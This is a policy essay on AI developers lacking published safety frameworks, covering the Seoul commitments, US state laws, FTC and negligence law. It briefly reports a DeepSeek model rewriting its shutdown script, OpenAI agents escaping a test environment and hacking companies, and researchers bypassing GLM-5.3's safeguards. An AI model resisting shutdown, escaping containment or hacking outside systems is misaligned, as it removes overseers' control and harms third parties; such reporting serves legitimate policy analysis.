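# How the law can reach AI developers that have no published safety framework

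## Safety frameworks and the developers that have none

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states how it assesses severe risks from its models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and what it does when those risks appear. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. The first appeared in September 2023 and was voluntary. Since then, the European Union's AI Act and statutes in California, New York and Illinois have set safety duties for developers of the most capable models. Some developers of capable models have still not published a framework, including a few that had promised one.

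A frontier model usually means a model near the best of its time. The three state laws use the term more narrowly, for a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Engineers call this total the training compute and count it in FLOP (floating-point operations). It gives only a rough idea of what a model can do.

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Some developers keep them on their own servers and sell access. Others release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. This matters for safety because a developer's filters run on its servers and are not included in the download. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that the safety organisation Concordia AI tested a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, with and without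 the provider's filters. The model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the filters and 12% of the time with them.

### What a framework contains

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea of safety frameworks in 2023 and has compared the published ones since. The latest edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve of them.

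Most safety frameworks work as a chain of conditions. The developer starts with threat models, which are plausible ways a model's abilities could lead to a catastrophe. For each one, it sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the model would make that route to catastrophe seriously easier. It then runs evaluations to test how close the model is to the threshold. If the model reaches it, the policy calls for tighter security to prevent theft of the weights and stronger safeguards against misuse by customers. If the developer cannot provide these, it holds back the release or stops the training.

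OpenAI's policy ties safeguards to two capability thresholds for biology and chemistry. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices with some relevant training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools they had in 2021. OpenAI then requires safeguards before it deploys the model. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole engineering process without a human. OpenAI then requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

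Such tests can underestimate what a model can do. A model may fail a task under a plain prompt but succeed with better tools, so some developers also promise in their policies to do elicitation, a serious attempt to bring out everything the model can do before anyone concludes that it is safe.

METR sorts the contents into nine elements and counts how many of the twelve policies have each:

| Element | What the developer undertakes | Policies |
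|---|---|---|
| Deployment safeguards | Limit misuse of dangerous capabilities | 12 |
| Accountability | Set up internal or outside oversight | 12 |
| Updating | Revise the policy over time | 12 |
| Security of weights | Protect the model from theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | Name the abilities that call for new measures | 9 |
| Timing of evaluations | Test at stated stages or intervals | 9 |
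| Conditions for halting deployment | Hold a release until safeguards are ready | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | Stop work on the model until then | 8 |
| Full elicitation | Test in a way that does not understate the model | 7 |

The elements found in every policy demand little of the company. Commitments that could stop a launch are less common. Magic, Cohere and NVIDIA state no condition for halting deployment, and Cohere's document has only four of the nine elements and focuses more on risks such as malware and discriminatory outputs than on catastrophic ones. METR records only whether an element is present, so a vague sentence about oversight counts the same as a detailed procedure.

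The policies also disagree on what makes a risk severe. According to excerpts in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI's threshold is thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The threshold at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Anthropic has different thresholds in two documents. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, dated March 2026, starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, close to the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk. Its older Responsible Scaling Policy uses the word "catastrophic" only for far more extreme outcomes.

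### The Seoul commitments

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of it, up to 3.4. The AI Seoul Summit of May 2024 turned a practice of a few companies into an expectation. There the UK and Republic of Korea governments announced, in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), that sixteen organisations had promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The other seven were Mistral from France, Cohere from Canada, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, the Technology Innovation Institute and G42 from Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai) from China.

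The text commits signatories to define when a severe risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep the risk below that point. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that governments expected to see the results before the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025. Four more companies signed after Seoul: Magic, NVIDIA and the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax.

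By December 2025, ten months after the Paris deadline, twelve of the twenty had published a framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores each framework on 65 criteria, also covers twelve. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the signatories, lists six that had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. It separately lists IBM, which had summarised its existing governance practices without addressing severe risks in a framework, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

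### Developers without a framework in 2026

METR's index follows companies that signed. The Future of Life Institute's Index also includes some that never signed, because the institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, chooses companies mainly by the strength of their models. For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, under 37 indicators in six domains. They relied mostly on public documents, plus a company survey that Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not return.

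Seven outside reviewers then gave letter grades for the domains they knew, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the domain grades to get each company's overall grade. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The reviewers had five safety frameworks to read, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had published none. DeepSeek and Mistral received an F in the safety frameworks domain. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, partly because the reviewers gave them some credit for having dedicated safety teams.

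Axios notes, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, that the Future of Life Institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern. The grades can fairly be treated as the opinion of one camp. That matters less for whether a framework has been published, because anyone can check, and METR separately lists Mistral and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) as having none. However, another of the institute's tables, which covers eight companies, records Z.ai's framework as published and partly in effect. The institute examined the question in more detail for its July edition and found no such document, so that finding deserves more trust.

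Mistral objected on other grounds, telling Axios that the institute's approach penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can decide how to deploy a model and which safety controls to build in. But leaving safeguards to customers would not prevent a developer from testing its model for severe risks before release and publishing its method, which Mistral had promised in Seoul to do.

DeepSeek, which also releases open weights, has since done so. On 3 December 2026 it published a twelve-page summary of a policy on systemic risk. Yicai Global, in *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), describes how the policy sorts each unreleased model into one of three tiers, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control:

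- L1 is for a model weaker in that area than the strongest open-weight model available. DeepSeek may release its weights after the applicable safety assessment.
- L2 is for a model that equals or beats the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the leading closed ones. Release requires an analysis against DeepSeek's "red lines", measures to reduce the risk, and the consent of an ethics committee.
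- L3 is for a model that equals or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek may release the weights only if its assessment shows a sufficient safety margin below the red lines and it keeps a written record. The committee must consent here too.

DeepSeek will also test every open-weight candidate without its server-side safeguards, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), because anyone who downloads the model will be able to run it without them.

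DeepSeek's policy meets the definition of a safety framework and brings the total to thirteen, up from METR's twelve, but it has weaknesses. Its tiers depend on what competitors have released, so a model could drop from L3 to L1 with no change in its abilities once a rival publishes stronger weights. The committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's own teams, including product and operations, and it invites outside experts only when necessary. According to ChinaTechNews, the policy relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numbers, and DeepSeek does not commit to publishing the full analysis behind a decision on its strongest models.

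Of the four companies without a framework in July, DeepSeek is the only one known to have published one since. The others have kept releasing models. In October 2026 Mistral announced Mistral Large 4, its largest model yet at a trillion parameters, and promised to release the weights by the end of that month. Mistral rates it state of the art among open models for work that includes cybersecurity, a risk area that most frameworks cover. In early December Alibaba released another open model in its Qwen series. MiniMax, one of METR's six, launched a new flagship model the same week.

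Four prominent laboratories did not sign at Seoul, do not appear in the July Index, and were not among METR's twelve in December 2025. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, are Chinese. Former leaders of OpenAI founded the start-ups Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. The evidence on these four is thinner than on Mistral or Alibaba Cloud, because nobody has graded them in the same way and a company can publish a framework at any time, as DeepSeek did.

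The Chinese companies also publish few safety test results. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese developers, including ByteDance and Moonshot, released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match a published safety result to 31 of them, or 3.6%, and only nine had one by the day of launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The 857 must include many minor models that nobody would expect to be tested on biological weapons, and the share for flagship models may well be higher. But SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 of the models.

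### Four situations that look alike

"Has no safety framework" can describe companies in quite different positions, and the law has something different to work with in each.

**The developer never promised a framework.** Alibaba Cloud, ByteDance, Moonshot, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines did not sign the Seoul commitments, so they have broken no pledge by not publishing a framework. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai did sign the safety commitments of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's industry ministry. The commitments include defining realistic risk baselines, evaluating models for safety and reliability, and assessing how others might abuse AI in frontier fields. One of the Index's reviewers dismissed such signatures as "generic and used only as a reference". Since the developers that did not sign at Seoul never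 promised to publish a framework, a duty to do so has to come from legislation.

**The developer promised a framework but did not publish it.** Mistral, Z.ai and the four other signatories on METR's list are in this position. When the institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, Mistral and Z.ai were sixteen months past the Paris deadline. A customer or an official can at least compare these developers' conduct with a public statement, whatever legal force it turns out to have.

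**The developer published a thin document.** xAI's Risk Management Framework, last updated in August 2025, includes numerical thresholds and a threat model for chemical and biological weapons that identifies five steps at which xAI's systems should withhold detailed help. METR finds six of its nine elements in the framework. The missing ones are conditions for halting development, full elicitation and a timetable for evaluations. The document outlines procedures that xAI "may utilize". The Index's reviewers found no one with the authority to act on the thresholds and no body that advises, audits or oversees. They called the thresholds "effectively non-binding" and gave xAI a D for its framework, one step above the D- they gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which had no framework. A law that required only that a framework exist would pass xAI and fail the other two, although the reviewers considered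 the difference slight.

**The developer has a document that the public cannot see.** In September 2025 DIGITIMES relayed a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks. The evaluation's scope and timing remained unknown, and DeepSeek could not be reached for comment. Experts told the newspaper that Chinese firms keep such work quiet to avoid unsettling the market, whereas American companies publish risk reports partly to help raise money. SemiAnalysis also acknowledges that the companies it reviewed may have tested in private. In Europe, a regulator can obtain documents that a developer never publishes, which matters for Mistral. Only an authority with the power to demand documents can tell whether a company has tested in private or not tested at all.

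Within fifteen months, DeepSeek went from a rumoured private evaluation to a public summary of an internal policy. Outsiders can compare that summary with the company's next release, but Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, writes that it remains to be seen whether AI companies will strictly follow safety commitments they wrote for themselves, especially when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

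## How a company's promise differs from a legal duty

DeepSeek wrote its own risk policy, can change it, and will decide for itself whether a release complies. A company under a legal duty loses some of that control. How much depends on the statute, and the American state laws leave developers more freedom than one might expect of a legal duty.

### Five points of comparison

A voluntary commitment binds only the company that makes it. Twenty companies accepted the Seoul commitments, but DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud were not among them. A statute applies to every company that fits its definition, whether or not the company agrees. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, places its main duties on large frontier developers. A company is in this group if it has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model as the state laws define it, and if it and its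 affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A start-up with an excellent model and little revenue therefore does not have those duties until its revenue passes that threshold.

The company also decides what it promises, even where governments supply an outline. The Seoul text let each signatory set its own threshold for intolerable risk, and these range from about a hundred deaths at xAI to thousands at OpenAI. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois all defined catastrophic risk as death or serious injury to more than fifty people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. But they did not fix the capability thresholds. A large frontier developer must describe in its frontier AI framework how it defines and assesses those thresholds, and it can set them high.

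A company can change its own policy whenever it likes, without anyone's permission. Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy to version 3.2 on 29 April 2026 and has since reached version 3.4. Changing a statute takes a legislature, and the process can be slow. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier Californian safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues published that advice in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), and SB 53 became law that autumn. The slow process prevents a company from dropping a legal duty when it changes its mind, but it can also keep an outdated threshold in force. Bommasani and colleagues therefore advise lawmakers to include ways to update thresholds or replace the measure they use. Officials can act much faster when they already have the power. In June 2026,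 according to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 under an export-control directive, within days of the model's public release.

Nobody has to check whether a company keeps a voluntary commitment. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the White House obtained safety promises from American and Canadian companies in 2023 without creating any way to monitor them. METR and the Future of Life Institute fill this gap using public documents, but the institute concedes that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true. A legal duty normally comes with an official who can enforce it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) summarizes the three state laws as dealing with transparency, safety frameworks and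 incident reporting. Because developers must report critical safety incidents, the authorities learn about some that a company would rather keep quiet.

A company that breaks a voluntary commitment risks embarrassment, and perhaps a claim under consumer or negligence law. Mistral and Z.ai missed the Seoul deadline, but the commitments gave governments no way to penalize them. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a large frontier developer, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, so the bad publicity may do more harm than the fine.

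A promise can still be stricter than the law. The state laws centre on documents and reports, whereas the Seoul signatories pledged to give up a model whose risks they could not contain, though ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* noted that the commitments came with many caveats. Companies sometimes go further than the law in practice. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits (tools that turn a software flaw into a break-in) entirely on its own. It limited access to trusted defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By September, Z.ai had released the weights of GLM-5.3, a model with strong abilities of the same kind, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* by Anthropic researchers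 (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's restraint gave defenders a few months' head start but did not oblige Z.ai to do the same.

### How promises have held up

The most demanding promise in a safety framework is to pause if a model approaches a danger threshold. In its July 2026 Index, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to do so unilaterally.

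Anthropic had promised to pause unilaterally but now promises only to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour. One of the Index's reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also backslid. The reviewers saw the same weakness in every developer's framework: "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices".

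Anthropic explained its change by arguing in its policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, policy writers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had argued in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors and computing providers behind billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate commitments that cut into returns.

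A conditional pledge has some value if its conditions are clear. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. The Future of Life Institute objects that these proposals leave open what would trigger the pause, what would end it and who would decide. A company could therefore support such a pause without ever having to begin one.

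The pause pledges weakened, but the same Index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. The timing alone does not prove that the law was the cause. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework is clearly connected to the law, because it states that it uses the statutory thresholds, and the company keeps it separate from the voluntary policy in which it had promised to pause.

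Pausing is an extreme case, and most promises require less. Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on the eight commitments those companies had made to the White House in 2023 and 2024, on matters such as outside testing, watermarks and the security of model weights. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each worded as in the original text. For each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, they searched the company's own publications up to the end of 2024. A company scored 1 if its documents showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 if they did not.

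The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%, although Apple had signed only in July 2024 and had about five months to produce evidence. The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

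A score of 0 can mean that a company did nothing, or that it did the work and published nothing about it. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a company has good reason to keep quiet about how it guards its weights. Some signatories hardly develop models of their own, so that promise suited them badly. A score of 1 doesn't show that the promise caused the conduct, because the company might have taken the same step without promising it. The 53% is best read as the share of promised conduct that an outsider could confirm. The first seven signatories also limited their promises to models more powerful than the industry's current best, so on a literal reading a company that stayed just behind the leader had promised nothing.

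Compliance with the Seoul promise is publicly visible, because the promise was to publish. Twelve of the twenty signatories (60%) had done so by December 2025. That rate is not far from the White House average, even though a company can keep the Seoul promise by posting a document.

### The argument for covering developers that promised nothing

The case for extending a legal duty to these developers has four premises:

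1. Promises leave some developers out.
2. Those developers can cause harm comparable to that of the developers with frameworks.
3. Competition penalises a company that binds itself alone.
4. The law can reach the remaining developers at an acceptable cost.

Promises leave some developers out. Four of the nine companies in the July Index had no safety framework, and DeepSeek's policy summary in December reduces that to three. A developer without a framework may still take some care. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. But Z.ai had published no framework that would let an outsider tell whether two weeks was enough, or whether its next model will be evaluated the same way. Chinese developers must also follow domestic rules that require them to remove unlawful content and report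 it to the authorities, though the Future of Life Institute notes that the reporting rule is not directly tied to catastrophic risks.

### How far behind these developers are

Whether developers without a framework can do comparable harm depends partly on how far their models trail the best. Researchers usually measure this gap for open-weight models as a group. Hedlin (2026) observes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, so this measure is a fair guide to several developers without a framework. But open-weight developers and developers without a framework are not identical groups, since Amazon releases open weights and has published a framework.

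*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that puts models from different years on one scale. For each major open-weight model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a stronger open model. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, in which case the real gap is wider.

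Cybersecurity has had more attention than any other dangerous field. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives the most recent estimate, for the research group Epoch AI. The group's earlier estimates of the overall lag appear in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Two government bodies have run their own tests. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and the UK's AI Security Institute published its results in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

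| Source | Date | Field | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Overall | Average of leading models | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Overall | Average of leading models | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Overall | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
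| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Overall | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |

The latest figures suggest a lag of about three months overall and about six months in cybersecurity. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 instead suggest a longer lag overall than in cybersecurity. The bodies use different tests and models, so the rough size of the lag is more reliable than the difference between fields.

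AISI describes its tests in the most detail. On 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in that attack as a closed model released almost seven months before it. The simulated network had no active defenders, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these results.

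A model six months behind the leaders can still be dangerous if the leaders were already dangerous six months ago. Researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that its developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. That was a company's test of a competitor, but others found much the same with earlier models. The safety non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, and it refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, AISI tried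 again until it complied.

The lag gives defenders time to repair software with stronger models before attackers have similar ones, so a follower does less harm than the leader could have done by releasing the same capability first and without limits. The harm is still not negligible, particularly since nobody can withdraw weights after release. For cyberattacks, the premise holds for Z.ai and probably for DeepSeek. The evidence on biological weapons is thinner, and none of these estimates covers Mistral. Lawmakers cannot infer how capable a developer's models are from its lack of a framework.

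### Whether competition punishes restraint

Companies blame competition for their weaker pledges, and many of their staff agree. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing development. The petition states that no single laboratory can risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

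Two laboratories that would both prefer that both slow down can face what game theory calls a prisoner's dilemma. A laboratory that races gets ahead if the other slows and keeps its position if the other races. Each therefore does better to race whatever the other does, so both race, though neither wanted that result. A law that applies to both can change this by penalizing racing.

This account also excuses the companies that give it, and the evidence for it is mostly their own testimony. Some companies have held back on their own. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the breach had forced it to pause model training. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the general public. These cases weaken the premise but don't refute it, because a company gives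 up much less by pausing briefly after a frightening incident, or by limiting a release, than by making an open-ended promise to stop.

Competition, however, is a poor explanation for why Mistral and Z.ai have no published framework. A company that pauses for long loses ground to its rivals, but publishing a policy does it little harm, and a dozen competitors have done so while continuing to release models. Competitive pressure is therefore a stronger argument for a legal duty to stop than for a duty to publish. But a national duty to stop would recreate the problem between countries, because a country that stopped alone could fall behind. Axios reports that American laboratories and policymakers fear a unilateral slowdown would hand the lead to China.

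### What the law would cost, and who would gain

The last premise is the hardest to establish. A state can fine a company that has offices and customers on its territory. It has less power over a foreign developer that gives away its model weights, and no order can retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

Strict rules could also take away some benefits of open-weight models. AISI points out that users can run these models privately, adapt them to particular tasks and rely on them not to change, and that some safety research is possible only with access to the weights. The largest companies seem able to handle the burden of a written framework, since five of them updated theirs as the deadlines approached. Those updates don't show whether small developers could do the same, and the burden on small developers depends on where lawmakers set the threshold.

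Critics also ask who benefits from safety legislation. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, notes that the big American laboratories are issuing warnings while losing commercial ground to low-priced open-weight models from China. Benchmark scores and prices both support the point about lost ground. *Are open models catching up*, by SemiAnalysis, gives Meta's open Llama 2 a combined benchmark score of 39.9, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, but by December 2024 DeepSeek V3 had 94.1 against 95.5 for GPT-4o. AISI calculated that a long run of its network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

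Leading laboratories have strongly criticized open weights. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". Mistral, however, told Axios that "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else" is itself a risk, and that open models which outsiders can examine are the check on it.

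The suspicion that large AI companies want strict rules to protect their sales is reasonable, but it does not settle whether the risk is real. Two governments and several independent groups, which have no sales to protect, have measured what the open models can do. The large companies also disagree about policy. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a July 2026 letter, organised by Microsoft, in defence of open weights. Its 235 signatory companies included NVIDIA, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute urges OpenAI and Google DeepMind to bring their public-policy positions into line with their safety commitments, which suggests that the two companies are not already lobbying for strict rules. The revenue test in the state laws also puts the heaviest duties on the companies that critics suspect of wanting them.

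The objection applies most strongly to rules that only a developer with closed weights could obey, such as a duty to monitor every user, and much less to a duty to test a model before release and publish the method. DeepSeek, one of the cheapest rivals that this duty would supposedly burden, already promises in its own policy to test before release.

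## What general law demands of a developer that has promised nothing

A developer that has promised nothing, and earns too little for the main duties in the state laws to apply, must still obey older laws that cover every business. These forbid misleading customers, treating them unfairly or injuring people through carelessness. In June 2026 the US government also used its export-control powers to force a released model offline within hours. These laws require very different things of a company that stays silent about safety.

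### Deception and the advantage of silence

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choice. The FTC does not have to show that the company meant to mislead. Every state has a similar law, and most of these let consumers sue, which section 5 does not.

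Suppose two developers release equally capable models without testing whether the models help with biological weapons. The first developer had published a framework promising that test, and the second had published nothing. The danger to the public is the same, but only the first developer has made a false statement.

The same problem arose with privacy policies. In 1998 the FTC accused GeoCities, a web-hosting company, of sharing members' personal information without permission after promising not to. Sites with no privacy policy had an advantage because they could not be accused of breaking one. California removed that advantage in 2003 by requiring commercial websites that collect Californians' personal information to post a policy and follow it.

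Cases against AI companies have also started from what the companies said. In its 2023 investigation of OpenAI, the FTC demanded the company's public statements about its products' capabilities, limitations or risks, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms*. Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* reports that a federal magistrate judge has let customers pursue part of a lawsuit over how Anthropic advertised the usage limits of its top paid plans. That lawsuit isn't about safety, but a claim that a developer broke its safety framework would also compare what the company said with what it did.

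A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to publish nothing, or to publish something too vague to violate. xAI's list of procedures that it "may utilize" would be hard to prove false, and so would Anthropic's current promise to consider pausing. This doesn't show that the companies chose that wording out of fear of liability. Thirteen companies have published frameworks despite the risk, presumably because they saw some benefit.

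Few developers are silent about everything. Z.ai, for example, announced that it had evaluated GLM-5.3 for safety before releasing it. That claim could be deceptive if it were untrue. A company can also deceive with a half-truth, such as advertising a model as safe while omitting a test that showed otherwise.

Even against a company that broke its framework, a deception claim has weaknesses. The FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to consumers, and someone who pays for a chatbot to draft emails may never have heard of the company's biological-weapons threshold. A company can also amend its framework before departing from it. For a first violation of section 5, the FTC can usually only order the company to stop, and it can seek fines if the company disobeys.

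### When silence can be unfair

A practice can be unfair under section 5 even if the company never made a statement about it. The practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. In 1984 the FTC applied this test to International Harvester, which knew that hot fuel could spurt from the tanks of its tractors and had not adequately warned farmers. The commission found this failure to warn unfair, though not deceptive.

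The FTC later used its authority over unfair practices against companies with poor computer security. In 2015 a federal appeals court let it pursue the Wyndham hotel group, although no regulation specified what security a hotel needed. Three years later another appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order required a reasonable security programme without specifying what the company had to do or stop doing. An order requiring a developer to adopt "an adequate safety framework" could fail for the same reason.

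Releasing a dangerous model without testing it might be unfair, but the legal standard for unfairness fits that case poorly. Most victims of a biological attack would not be the developer's customers. A catastrophe that is very unlikely in any one year may not count as "likely", and the developer could point to the benefits of a cheap model that anyone can adapt.

The FTC may soon have to decide how far to take the argument. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, after several had disclosed that their agents had hacked external websites, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The investigation covers possible unfair or deceptive acts, according to ABC News reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks*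 (2026), but the agency has not described the conduct it is examining. Washenko's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* (2026) reports that the agency subpoenaed the two companies in October.

The FTC's power to demand information may matter more than its power to punish when a developer has made no safety promises. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency demand reports from companies even if it doesn't suspect them of a violation. In September 2025 it ordered seven providers of AI chatbots to describe their safety practices and their products' effects on children within 45 days, according to PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures* (2025). The FTC could likewise ask a developer without a published framework what it tests for, though the answer would go to the agency and not necessarily to the public.

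### Negligence and the tugs without radios

Negligence law requires anyone whose conduct creates a foreseeable risk of injury to take reasonable care. It has no revenue or computing threshold. A claimant generally has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the claimant's injury.

A developer might argue that it did only what similar companies do. The classic rebuttal is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1932. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, and other tugs that received them took shelter, but these two had no working radios. Their owner pointed out that hardly any tug company supplied radios.

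Judge Learned Hand held that the tugs were unseaworthy anyway. He wrote that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". A suitable radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and a tug towing barges along an exposed coast needed the forecasts. Hand was applying the maritime rule that a vessel must be fit for its voyage, but American courts have long used his reasoning in negligence cases.

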